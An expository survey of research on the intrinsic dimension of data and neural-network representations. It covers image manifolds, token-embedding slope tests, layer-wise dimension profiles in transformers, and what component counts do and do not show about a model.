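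Part of the disagreement probably comes from scale. The diffusion method measures a tiny region around one image, where a direction counts even if digits vary only slightly along it. Distances between neighbouring images are much larger, so slight variation hardly affects them. The diffusion estimates also depend on how well the model was trained, and Stanczuk and colleagues recommend taking the largest result over several starting images, which raises the estimate. For the digit 9, Kiani and colleagues found 104 rather than 152. The intrinsic dimension of MNIST is therefore uncertain by about a factor of ten, although every estimate is well below 784, the number of pixels.

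### Separate manifolds for separate classes

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Brown and colleagues doubted that this holds for images, since a handwritten 8 seems to vary in more ways than a 1. They also suspected that the classes lie on separate pieces. We can gradually bend any 2 into any other 2, but a shape halfway between a 2 and an 8 is neither. Their *union of manifolds hypothesis* is that images lie on several separate manifolds that may differ in dimension. Only the difference in dimension conflicts with the ordinary manifold hypothesis, because separate manifolds of equal dimension together still count as one manifold.

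Brown and colleagues tested whether the data lie in separate pieces by using generators that turn random noise into images through a continuous function. They proved that if the noise comes from a connected region, the generated images also form a connected set, apart from technical exceptions. A single generator therefore cannot exactly reproduce data in separate pieces, but a set of generators, one per piece, can. They trained one generator on all the images and, with the same amount of computation, a separate generator for each class. To control for the extra parameters, they also trained separate generators on random groups of images. The table gives FID scores, which measure how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

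| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 19.1 | 51.2 | 89.8 | 146.7 | 145.0 |
| One per random group | 23.7 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 154.7 | 146.5 |
| One per class | 13.5 | 36.8 | 83.7 | 133.3 | 209.9 |

Splitting by class clearly helped on three datasets. On SVHN, random groups did slightly better, though the errors are large. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class. A second type of generator gave similar results, except that splitting by class also helped on SVHN.

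They call disconnected data the simplest explanation for the improvement. But generating only trousers is easier than generating all clothing, even if thin chains of intermediate images connect the classes. The result is good evidence that classes form well-separated clusters and weaker evidence that the gaps between them are completely empty.

They then ran the maximum-likelihood estimator on each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN. To check for random error, they drew 11 subsamples of each class, usually of 1,000 images. The estimates varied much less within a class than between classes, again except on SVHN. Sampling noise therefore does not explain the differences between classes, but systematic error still could, because curvature and uneven density could bias the estimator more for some classes than for others. The diffusion estimates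 for digits also differ by class, which makes a real difference more likely.

Ignoring such differences produces misleading averages. Brown and colleagues mixed the dog pictures, which had an estimated dimension of 22, with an equal number of generated pictures, which had an estimated dimension of 3. The estimate for the mixture was 5, which is close to the harmonic mean of the two separate estimates but accurate for neither group.

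*A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) therefore defines a *local* intrinsic dimension for each point, the dimension of the manifold containing that point. Even this leaves out some possibilities. Brown and colleagues note that the dimension could vary within one connected piece, and that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may overlap.

### The images that networks accept

A classifier can sort photographs well without learning the low-dimensional set on which they lie. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared natural images of a concept, such as cats, with the larger set of all images that a network confidently classifies as that concept, which they call the network's *perceptual manifold*. To sample from this manifold, they started from random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the network's probability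 for "cat" until it passed 0.9.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. Natural images in one class had a participation ratio of about 10 and a TwoNN estimate of about 20. The images that a standard network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted had a participation ratio of about 3,060 and a TwoNN estimate of at least 500. On ImageNet, the participation ratio of the accepted set was over 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, while natural concepts stayed at roughly 20. For CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, the accepted set for "a photo of a bedroom" was similar in size to the one for a string of random letters.

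Calling the accepted set a manifold adds little. A network's probability changes continuously with the pixels, so if it exceeds 0.9 for one image, it also exceeds 0.9 for every image close enough to it. The accepted set therefore has the full intrinsic dimension of 3,072 for any such network, and TwoNN's estimate of 500 is far too low. The participation ratio of 3,060 is more informative, but the search starts from random pixels, which already spread evenly over all 3,072 directions, so part of that value may come from the starting points.

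The comparison is still relevant to why invisible changes to an image can fool a network. Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set of images a network accepts as, say, "cat" as an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ placed at random in $D$ dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about $(D-d)/6$, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. For CIFAR-10, this distance is about 500 if $d$ is small. It falls to about 50 if the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions, which puts almost every image close to the "cat" set. Across 18 networks, those with smaller participation ratios were harder to fool.

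### Token embeddings and the slope test

Michael Robinson, Sourya Dey and Tony Chiang devised a test that can run on real data and applied it to the token embeddings of four language models. For each token, they count how many other tokens lie within distance $r$ and plot the count against $r$ on logarithmic axes. On a manifold of dimension $d$, the count grows as $r^d$, so the plot is a straight line with slope $d$.

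The line should stay straight as long as $r$ is below the reach. Beyond the reach, the ball around a token can include a part of the manifold that is far away along the manifold but close in space, and this alone can change the slope. A significant change of slope below the reach means that no manifold with that reach fits the data, at least if the tokens are spread evenly. A manifold with a smaller reach, with sharper bends or narrower gaps, could still fit.

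The test also has a weaker null hypothesis, called a *fiber bundle*, which allows for structure at two scales. For a point in the middle of a strip 0.1 wide and 10 long, doubling a radius of 0.01 quadruples the number of neighbours, because the ball is still inside the strip. Doubling a radius of 1 only doubles the number, because the ball already covers the whole width, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. Noise around a curve has the same effect, so Robinson and colleagues let the slope fall as the radius grows, but never rise. A point on a thread near a disc violates this hypothesis because the slope is 1 until the ball reaches the disc and then increases.

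Each token has three tests, all with a significance threshold of 0.001. The first rejects the manifold hypothesis if the slope changes significantly. The other two reject the fiber bundle hypothesis if the slope increases significantly, one at smaller radii and the other at larger radii.

| Model | Tokens | Reject the manifold | Reject the bundle, smaller / larger radius | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
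|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at about 0.1% of the tokens in each model. In GPT-2 these are mostly tokens that can only begin a word, such as "nuance" and "laughable". Several of the tokens where the test rejects the fiber bundle hypothesis have more than one meaning or grammatical role, such as "affect" and "monitor", and Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings cause the irregularities.

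They also conclude, more broadly, that none of the four embedding tables is a single manifold, because a single manifold has the same dimension everywhere and the tokens' dimensions vary widely. At smaller radii, a quarter of GPT-2's tokens have a dimension of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more. Dey, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis*, had already found a similar split. They fitted one slope per token and obtained a median dimension of 15.8 for GPT-2's 1,694 numeric tokens and 498 for the others. They described the embeddings as a *stratified manifold*, a set made of pieces with different dimensions.

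### How strong the evidence is

If the 0.001 threshold applied to each token separately, chance alone would produce about 50 false rejections each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 each in Llemma and Mistral, which is close to the 68, 54, 33 and 40 observed, respectively. The paper describes its smallest p-values as adjusted for multiple testing, and if the whole list is adjusted in that way, chance is not a plausible explanation. Even if the p-values are unadjusted, the smallest one in each model stays below 0.01 when multiplied by the number of tokens, so the evidence still supports at least one irregular token per model, but perhaps not dozens.

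Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, but the tokens that fail the test are almost entirely different in the two models. If the irregularities arose because tokens have multiple meanings, we would expect more overlap. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to training, but rejections due to chance would also differ between models.

The very high dimensions at small radii are hard to take literally. With a slope of 389, the number of tokens within the radius goes from one to all 50,257 when the radius grows by only 2.8%. With a slope of 4,096, it reaches Llemma's whole vocabulary when the radius grows by 0.25%. Such slopes mean that a token's neighbours are all nearly the same distance away, as they would be in random high-dimensional data. Llemma's lower quartile, median and upper quartile are all exactly 4,096, the number of coordinates, which looks like an upper limit on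 the estimate. Dey and colleagues found a median of 10.5 for Llemma's non-numeric tokens by fitting over all radii. The fall from 389 to 14 in GPT-2 is therefore good evidence that the dimension depends strongly on scale, but 389 is not a reliable count of degrees of freedom.

Uneven density can also change the slope, because the theorem behind the test assumes that tokens are spread evenly over the manifold. For example, if tokens lie on a straight line and a crowded stretch begins near one of them, that token might have 10 others within distance 1 and 1,000 within distance 2. The slope between these radii would be $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$, although the line has dimension 1 and infinite reach. Token embeddings form clusters, so some rejections may be due to crowding rather than a break in the manifold.

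The result also depends on the reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by eye from the plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that reach is difficult to estimate. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a slope change could occur beyond it and would not count against a manifold. They accept that a manifold fitting the data would then be strongly curved.

The test does not reject the manifold hypothesis for 99.9% of tokens, but this is not evidence that they lie on a manifold. The test may have too few neighbours at small radii to detect a change, and the paper warns that a failure to reject is uninformative.

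A vocabulary is also a finite set, so its true intrinsic dimension is zero. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* points this out, and adds that the same is true of the hidden states for all finite prompts, because there are only countably many of them. This is correct but not very useful. Photographs with 256 brightness levels per pixel are a finite set too, and researchers treat them as continuous because the steps between levels are small. The slope test addresses the more useful question of whether the embeddings look like a sample from a smooth set at distances larger than the gaps between them.

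### Do irregular tokens make the output unstable?

Robinson and colleagues go further and argue that prompts with irregular tokens will probably get less stable responses. They base this on a theorem about a model with a context of $w$ tokens and $\ell$ coordinates per embedding, from which we collect $m$ output tokens. Suppose all the embeddings lie inside some smooth manifold of dimension $d$. If

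$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w,$$

then for generic transformers, meaning all but exceptional choices of weights, the output preserves the shape of the set of token sequences, including its irregular points.

Both conditions can hold only if $d$ is less than half of $\ell$. With the small-radius medians, Mistral needs 97 output tokens and Pythia 217, which their contexts allow. GPT-2 narrowly fails, because $2 \times 389$ is more than its 768 coordinates, and Llemma fails by a wide margin. With the larger-radius medians, all four pass. But the dimension of a manifold that contains every token must be at least the highest local dimension, so the median underestimates $d$. It is also unclear whether training leads to one of the exceptional cases.

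The inference that irregular tokens make a model's responses unstable is even weaker. A transformer's scores for the next token change smoothly with its input vectors, so a cusp or pinch in the set of tokens does not make the scores jump. Robinson and colleagues did not measure whether responses to irregular tokens vary more, leaving that to future experiments.

They also argue that context cannot permanently remove the irregularities. Their lemma is that if the product of a manifold and a second space is a manifold, the second space must be a manifold too. This is false in general. In 1959, R. H. Bing constructed a space that is not a manifold but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. A token set is unlikely to resemble such a space, but the argument needs an extra condition to rule it out.

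### Weaker versions and hidden states

These results do not rule out manifold structure in small regions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* cites them as the reason it assumes manifold structure only locally, so different neighbourhoods can have different dimensions. It measures embeddings and gradients during training but does not test whether the neighbourhoods are manifolds.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* accepts the result for token embeddings but argues that the layers after them organise hidden states onto a smooth manifold. Mohamed Mabrok, its author, states this as a hypothesis and then checks what follows from it in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence has three parts:

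- The estimated intrinsic dimension was 1% to 3% of the ambient dimension, or about 8 to 23 for a model with 768 coordinates. Separate clusters or a stratified set would also give low estimates.
- Measured curvature was consistent with a smooth manifold. Mabrok does not report a test that could have rejected one.
- The share of states without a confident next token grew almost in proportion to the confidence margin, as the theory predicts. Any cloud with a smooth density would do the same for small margins, even one that filled all the dimensions.

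The hypothesis also sets no limit on volume or reach, so no finite set of hidden states could contradict it.

The best evidence for manifolds in hidden states concerns single quantities, such as the character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents along a curve. The slope test would be a fairer test of whole clouds of hidden states than any of these. Robinson and colleagues note that it works on any set of points, and running more prompts would produce as many hidden states as it needs.

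## Dimension across the layers of a language model

Many researchers have estimated the intrinsic dimension of hidden states at each layer of transformers, the networks behind most language models. The estimates usually rise in the early or middle layers and then fall, as they do in image classifiers. Several groups link the peak to a change in what the model computes. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rise in the estimates cannot reflect an increase in the actual dimension.

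### Protein and image transformers

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied the ESM-2 models, which fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, and the iGPT models, which predict the pixels of an image one after another. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all positions to get one point per protein or image, then applied TwoNN to these points.

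In ESM-2, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the layers, at about 20, 25 and 32 for the models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. In all three it then dropped to a plateau between 5 and 7, although the hidden states have 480 to 2,560 coordinates. Near the output it rose almost to its value at the input. In the iGPT models, the estimate peaked at about 25, 28 and 32 and fell to a minimum of about 22, then rose to a second, shallower peak in the two larger models.

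Layers on the plateau just after the peak were best at grouping distantly related proteins and, in iGPT, images of the same category. Valeriani and colleagues therefore suggest using the minimum of the profile to choose a layer when no labels are available. During ESM-2's training, the early peak appeared first, and the plateau dropped mainly between steps 10,000 and 30,000 of 500,000.

### The high-dimensional phase in language models

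Cheng and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of the last-position hidden states in five language models with 32 layers each. A peak in dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT-6.7B, where it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had a second peak near the output, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo-7B.

The researchers trained small classifiers on each layer's hidden states to find out what information the layers hold. The classifiers became worse at recovering a sentence's length, or which words it contained, at about the start of the peak. Within the peak, they reached or came close to their best performance at detecting two swapped words, a wrongly replaced noun or verb, or two clauses in the wrong order. Their accuracy at classifying film reviews by sentiment and comments by toxicity also levelled off there. OPT provides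 the best evidence that the changes in dimension and classifier results are linked, because its peak is about ten layers later and its classifier results also change later. But accuracy mostly stayed high after the estimated dimension had fallen, so a layer does not need a high dimension to hold this information.

Valeriani and colleagues found the most information about meaning in layers after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues found it within the peak. Their different methods could explain this. Valeriani and colleagues tested whether nearest neighbours share a category, which works only if the category has a large effect on distances. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier, which can also use a direction along which the points differ only slightly. Information about meaning could therefore appear during the peak and come to dominate the distances afterwards.

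Cheng and colleagues also compared layers by their *information imbalance*. For each of $N$ points, they found the nearest neighbour in layer A and looked up its rank by distance in layer B. Averaging the ranks and multiplying by $2/N$ gives about 0 if A's neighbours predict B's, and about 1 if the layers are unrelated. Points that were nearest neighbours at the peak tended to be far apart in the first layer. The peak layers of different models predicted each other's neighbours well, though some layers outside the peaks did too.

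Models with an earlier peak predicted the next token better. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the start of the peak and the average surprisal (how unexpected the actual next token was to the model) was 0.65, with a p-value of 0.01. This p-value is valid only if the 15 combinations are independent, but a model's peak starts at nearly the same layer for all three text collections, so there are only about five independent values. With five values, a rank correlation of at least 0.7 in either direction arises by chance 23% of the time.

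The height of the peak had a weaker correlation of −0.46 with surprisal, so models with higher peaks tended to predict slightly better. The LessWrong post *intrinsic dimension of prompts in llms* reports the reverse relation within a single model, where prompts with more surprising tokens have a higher dimension. The two results are compatible because the first compares different models on the same text.

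The estimates also depend on the choice of scale. Gride compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours, and Cheng and colleagues chose $k$ by eye for each model and text collection, between 16 and 128 for normal text. They found that halving or doubling $k$ hardly changed the profiles. This is a mild test, because in 20 dimensions the 64th neighbour is only 3.5% farther away than the 32nd. Some comparisons involve a bigger difference in $k$, such as 32 for normal text and 128 for shuffled text for Llama on one collection of novels.

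### Layers where the model settles on an answer

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, tested whether the peak in dimension was linked to the model's choice of an answer. They gave 28 open-weight models multiple-choice questions and estimated the dimension of the vectors at the last position with TwoNN, Gride and the maximum-likelihood estimator. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, for vectors with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. To see whether a layer already held the answer, they converted its vector into token scores, as the model normally does only after the last layer.

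The clearest peaks were in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which each layer adds to the hidden state. The hidden states had smoother profiles. Accuracy often rose sharply just after the peak, though the researchers stress that this is only a correlation. They also describe the science questions inconsistently, reporting both a fairly flat profile with steadily rising accuracy and a sharp rise in accuracy right after the peak.

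On arithmetic prompts, accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise right after a low point in the dimension of the hidden states, rather than after a peak. So no single profile shape marks the layer where a model reaches its answer.

The dimension of the last layer also predicted accuracy poorly. Among the Llama models, it correlated negatively with accuracy, but the strength of the correlation varied a lot between datasets. Joshi and colleagues found no correlation across all the models that did better than the baseline.

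### Local dimension during fine-tuning

Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, tracked dimension during further training on a specific dataset. They took 60,000 token vectors from a text collection, found the 128 nearest neighbours of each, and ran TwoNN on each neighbourhood. They averaged the 60,000 results to get the mean local dimension.

The local estimates varied widely between tokens. Some of this variation is random error, which is about $1.2/\sqrt{128} \approx 11\%$ for TwoNN on 128 points. If the dimension were 7 for every token, random error would make the middle half of the estimates span about 1.0. The middle half actually spanned about 2.5, from 5.5 to 8, so the dimension probably does differ between tokens.

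Fine-tuning lowered the mean local dimension only for text like the training data. When researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, on customer-service dialogues, the mean for unseen dialogues dropped by 1.19 standard deviations. For Wikipedia and Reddit text, it changed by at most 0.1 standard deviations. The drop appeared in every layer and was largest in the middle layers and the last one. Comparing local dimension before and after fine-tuning could therefore help to show what kind of text a model was fine-tuned on.

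Ruppik and colleagues also propose mean local dimension as a warning sign during training that needs no labelled data. They tested this in three settings:

- **Delayed generalisation.** They trained small transformers on addition modulo 197. In models trained on enough of the sums, the dimension first rose and then fell, and the fall coincided with the improvement on unseen sums. With only 10% or 15% of the sums, the dimension stayed high and the model never generalised. The fall happened at the same time as the improvement, so it did not predict it in advance.
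- **When to stop.** In a model that tracks what a customer wants, the loss on validation data reached its minimum after 7,500 batches, but accuracy kept improving. The dimension was still falling at that point and levelled off at around 25,000 batches, together with accuracy.
- **Overfitting.** In a model that classifies emotions, the dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the data, then rose to about 8 while the validation loss increased. However, the model's average score over the emotion categories improved during the rise, so the rising dimension did not mean that the model was getting worse in every way.

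The researchers warn against comparing the values between model architectures, because the values depend on the sample and the neighbourhood size. Only the change from the starting value is meaningful.

### A claim about reasoning traces

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) claims that reasoning traces have an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 regardless of subject or model size, while their linear dimension varies widely. The traces came from more than 25,000 worked answers to law, science, code and mathematics questions, generated by two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

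The figure of 20 to 25 is the dimension of a set of prompts, not of the traces. Anderson computed it from one vector per question, the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. In another part of the paper, the range is 15 to 25.

The linear dimension, which is the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance, also describes only the prompts and ranged from 92 to 501. The counts for different subjects are hard to compare because there were 7,473 mathematics questions but only 500 science and 164 code questions. With 164 points, the count for code cannot exceed 155.

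Three of the eight counts are exactly 501, in models with 4,096 and 8,192 coordinates. This looks like a limit in the software, which may have computed only 500 components and returned 501 when they did not reach 95%. If so, the equal linear dimensions reported for mathematics in the two models show only that both are above 500.

Anderson also divides this count by the typical component count within a single trace. For law, the ratio fell from 9.82 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger one, which Anderson interprets as the larger model "untangling" its representation. Dividing the overall count by each ratio gives a count within a trace of 51 in four of the eight cases, including law in the smaller model, and about 280 for law in the larger model. A limit of 50 components in some runs would explain the repeated 51, so the drop in the ratio may only reflect a change in the settings.

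### Why a layer cannot raise the dimension

Schulte and Rügamer apply the theorem that they used for image classifiers to all such profiles: a layer that multiplies distances by at most a fixed factor $L$ cannot raise the dimension. One version concerns the *pointwise dimension*, which describes how the probability near a point shrinks with distance. If $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the distribution within distance $r$ of a point $x$, then

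$$d(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

On a surface, halving a small radius cuts the share to a quarter, so the pointwise dimension is 2.

A layer $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ maps all points within $\rho$ of $x$ to within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$. As the radius shrinks, the probability within that radius therefore cannot fall faster around $f(x)$ than around $x$, so the pointwise dimension at $f(x)$ cannot be higher than at $x$.

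TwoNN, Gride and the maximum-likelihood estimator all converge to the pointwise dimension as the number of points grows, so accurate estimates could never rise from one layer to the next. Researchers often reply that the estimates are too low but can still be compared between layers. Schulte and Rügamer argue that this cannot be true when the estimates rise, because a bias that affected every layer in the same way would not turn a constant or falling dimension into a rising one.

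### What drives the estimates in language models

Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and applied Gride at six scales to the representations at the last position. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers of all three models. They then examined the distances to look for the cause.

The distances between prompts grew through the layers. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by about the same amount, which pushes their ratio towards 1 and raises the estimated dimension. For example, if the 32nd and 64th neighbours are at distances 10 and 10.5, the ratio is 1.05 and the estimate is about 14. If both distances grow by 10, the ratio falls to 1.025 and the estimate rises to 28.

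The length of the hidden states grew in much the same way as the distances, and Schulte and Rügamer conclude that this expansion probably drives the profiles. The number of coordinates is the same in every layer, so it cannot explain the growth in distances, and the average cosine similarity between prompts hardly changed.

Longer vectors alone are not enough, however, because scaling all the vectors equally leaves the distance ratios unchanged. The ratios change only if the layers increase the distances to near and far neighbours by a similar amount, for example by adding new differences between prompts in many directions. In image classifiers, vectors tended to get shorter through the layers, so longer vectors cannot be the general cause.

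The estimates also rose and fell with the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues in all three language models, as they had in image networks. The evidence is only that the curves are similar, since no experiment changed one quantity and measured the effect on the other.

Other results suggest that TwoNN estimates are only loosely related to linear measures of dimension. The two moved in opposite directions in Lee and colleagues' experiment with shuffled sentences and across the layers in *Time in the Residual Stream*. The distances between neighbouring points, which TwoNN uses, therefore reflect something that the overall spread of variance does not.

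### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies less well to language models than to image classifiers because researchers usually measure the state at only one position. A layer computes the last position's new state from the states at all positions. The theorem limits the dimension of all the states taken together, but the dimension of the last position alone can still rise.

Suppose a prompt has 20 positions and the starting vector at each one varies in five independent ways. The whole input then has dimension 100, and the last position has dimension 5. A single attention layer could mix the other positions into the last one and raise its dimension well above 5. This is consistent with the theorem, which only requires the last position's dimension to stay at or below 100.

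We would expect the intrinsic dimension at the last position to rise in the early layers. In a model that adds no position information, all sequences that end in "the" have the same last vector before the first layer. If 5% of 10,000 sequences end in "the", 500 points coincide, and they separate only when attention brings in the earlier words. Schulte and Rügamer say the rise in language models contradicts their theorem, but the theorem does not apply in this way to their last-position measurements. It does apply to the image classifiers, where researchers measured the entire output of each layer.

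The same limit affects the other profiles. Joshi and colleagues found the clearest peaks in the outputs of feed-forward blocks. Each block computes its output from the hidden state that enters it, not from the previous block's output, so the dimension can rise from one block's output to the next without violating any rule.

In ESM-2, the dimension of the states averaged over positions fell to a plateau of 5 to 7 and then rose again. Later layers could not have raised it if all the positions together had a dimension of only 5 to 7, so the plateau that Valeriani and colleagues found is a property of the averages. The separate positions probably keep details that the average loses, because ESM-2 has to recover individual masked amino acids.

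Standard attention has no fixed limit $L$ on how much it stretches distances if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, but it does have one on any bounded region, so it still cannot raise the dimension. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks, and a tiny change in the input can abruptly change which ones are chosen. This cannot raise the dimension either, because there are only finitely many possible choices and the layer has a limit $L$ within each one.

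The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely small distances, but the estimates use the distances between actual neighbours. For example, 200 points spread over a strip 10 long and 0.01 wide are about 0.05 from their neighbours. This is more than the width of the strip, so an estimator gives a dimension of about 1. If a layer stretches the width by a factor of 1,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension is 2 in both cases. Getting an estimate of 2 before the stretch would require neighbours about 0.001 apart, which takes around 100,000 points.

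A measured rise in dimension can therefore mean that existing differences have become large enough to affect which points are neighbours, as in the brightness experiment on digit images. The representation has really changed, even though its dimension in the strict sense is the same. In practice, collecting more prompts will not show whether the strict dimension has risen, because neighbour distances shrink very slowly in high dimensions as points are added.

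**Finite vocabularies.** Schulte and Rügamer also show that the true dimension of a language model's hidden states is zero, because there are only countably many finite prompts. This holds in every layer, so the true dimension cannot change between layers, and the theorem about layers tells us nothing more about language models.

Schulte and Rügamer argue that photographs differ from text because we can imagine a smooth change from one picture to another but not from one token to another. But a discrete set can look high-dimensional at the distances we measure. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ sequences of 20 tokens, as many as the points of a grid with ten positions along each of 100 axes. Such a grid would look like a 100-dimensional solid at distances well above its spacing. It is therefore more useful to ask what dimension the states have at a stated scale.

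### What the profiles are still good for

Later work has tended to accept the objection. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* cites the theorem as a reason to use layer profiles to study geometry and the behaviour of estimators, rather than true dimension. In its tests on four image networks, three estimators showed similar rises and falls. But at the peak, two versions of the same calibrated method, which handled the angles between neighbours differently, gave estimates 100 to 214 dimensions apart.

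Differences in vector length can cause such gaps. In the same paper, the researchers multiplied each of a set of 70-dimensional Gaussian points by its own random factor, and one estimator gave a dimension of only 22.8. After they divided the factors out, it gave 71.9. If vector lengths become more or less uneven from layer to layer, the estimated dimension can therefore change even when the true dimension does not.

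Comparing the same layer on the same text before and after a change to the model avoids many of these problems. The fine-tuning results, which use this kind of comparison, show that the arrangement of neighbours changed for one sort of text and hardly changed for others. This is informative whether or not the estimate is a true dimension. Measuring vector lengths and entropy as well helps show whether a simpler change explains the result.

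Dimension profiles can also suggest which layers to examine. The peak that Cheng and colleagues found and the minimum that Valeriani and colleagues recommend can both be located without labels. A trained classifier is still needed to check whether the chosen layer holds the information of interest, because the two groups found the most information about meaning in different parts of the profile.

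A third use of intrinsic dimension requires only that its profile across layers be stable. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured TwoNN profiles to guide how much capacity each layer of a mixture-of-experts model should get. The estimates rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle to deep layers and fell gently towards the output. The shape was similar at two model sizes and already visible early in training, so designers could measure it on a small or partly trained model. A rule that uses only a layer's position would also separate early layers from late ones, so the test of this method is whether it beats such a rule.

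Schulte and Rügamer suggest using their theorem to test new estimators, since accurate estimates should never rise across the layers of a network. For a language model, the test has to use the states at all positions together, so an estimator has not failed if its estimates rise only at the last position. With 20 positions of 4,096 coordinates each, the vectors to measure have 81,920 coordinates.

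## What a dimension estimate shows about a model

Suppose a paper reports that ten principal components hold 95% of the variance of a language model's hidden states, and concludes that the model works with ten variables. The count can be correct and the conclusion false. Even if the count is not an artefact of a small sample or of smooth data, the conclusion needs four further assumptions:

- the remaining 5% of the variance makes no difference to what the model does;
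- later layers compute with the ten directions, and the states do not merely vary along them;
- each direction corresponds to one variable;
- the same ten directions are enough for inputs that the researchers did not test.

### Variance along a direction and its effect on the output

The effect of a component is easiest to calculate after the last layer, where the score of a token $t$ is the inner product of the hidden state with the token's vector $w_t$, plus a constant. If the principal components are $v_1, v_2, \dots$ with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the variance of the score is

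$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell_t) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(w_t \cdot v_i)^2.$$

Each component contributes its variance times the squared weight that the token's vector gives it to the variance of the token's score. If two components have variances of 95 and 5 and weights of 0.1 and 1, they contribute 0.95 and 5, so the component with 5% of the hidden states' variance produces 84% of the score's variance.

The largest component can have no effect on a network's output. One example is a small network with one input $x$, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and ten hidden units. Five units output $\max(x-t, 0)$ for $t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6$ and $0.8$, and the other five output $\max(-x-t, 0)$ for the same values of $t$. The network adds these ten outputs, with a weight of 0.2 for the two units with $t=0$ and 0.4 for the rest, and the sum is always within 0.01 of $x^2$.

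| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Ambient dimension of the hidden layer | 10 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 |
| Components for 95% of the variance | 2 |
| Directions that the output depends on | 1 |

The first principal component holds 72% of the variance. After centring, it takes opposite values for $x$ and $-x$. Since $x^2$ is the same for both, we could delete this component without changing the output. The second component holds 25% of the variance but produces about 98% of the variation in the output.

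### A count that theory predicted

A component count is much stronger evidence about a model when a theory gives the number in advance. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each combination of five symbols was a single token, which gave $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ tokens. The models received only the token numbers, which did not show that a token had five parts.

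To predict the next token as well as possible, a model has to keep track of what the tokens so far reveal about each process. For a process with three hidden states, it has to track the probability of each state. These probabilities add up to 1, so two numbers are enough. The four-symbol processes do not have hidden states of this kind, but their predictions also depend on two numbers.

A model could store this information in two ways. A *factored* code gives each process its own two directions, which takes $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions. A *joint* code stores one value for each of the $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and these vary in 242 dimensions.

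Both codes hold the same information. Suppose there were only two processes, each with two states, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that each process is in its first state. The factored code stores $p$ and $q$. The joint code stores $pq$, $p(1-q)$, $(1-p)q$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$, which vary in three dimensions. But $p$ and $q$ determine all four values, so the points lie on a curved surface. Similarly, both codes for all five processes have an intrinsic dimension of 10. Even a perfect neighbour-distance estimator would therefore give 10 for both, whereas a component count can distinguish them.

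Shai and colleagues applied the 95% rule to the points that each code would produce, and got 10 for the factored code and 135 for the joint code. They then measured the hidden states of a transformer, which have 120 coordinates. Before training, it took about 100 components to reach 95% of the variance. The count fell below 10 early in training and then levelled off at 11.

This model could not have given a count of 135, because it had only 120 coordinates. The case against the joint code therefore depends on larger models, with up to 480 coordinates, which also learned the factored code even though they had enough coordinates for the joint code.

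The count is informative because it can be compared with predictions. In the largest model, it could have been anything from 1 to 480. The two hypotheses predicted 10 and 135, and the measured count was 11. Without these predictions, a count of 11 would also be compatible with eleven unrelated variables, a single variable along a twisting curve, or a smooth spectrum that the threshold happened to cut there. The comparison also depends on the researchers having applied the same threshold to the theory and the model. The joint code has 242 dimensions, but 135 components hold 95% of its variance, so 135 is the right number to compare with.

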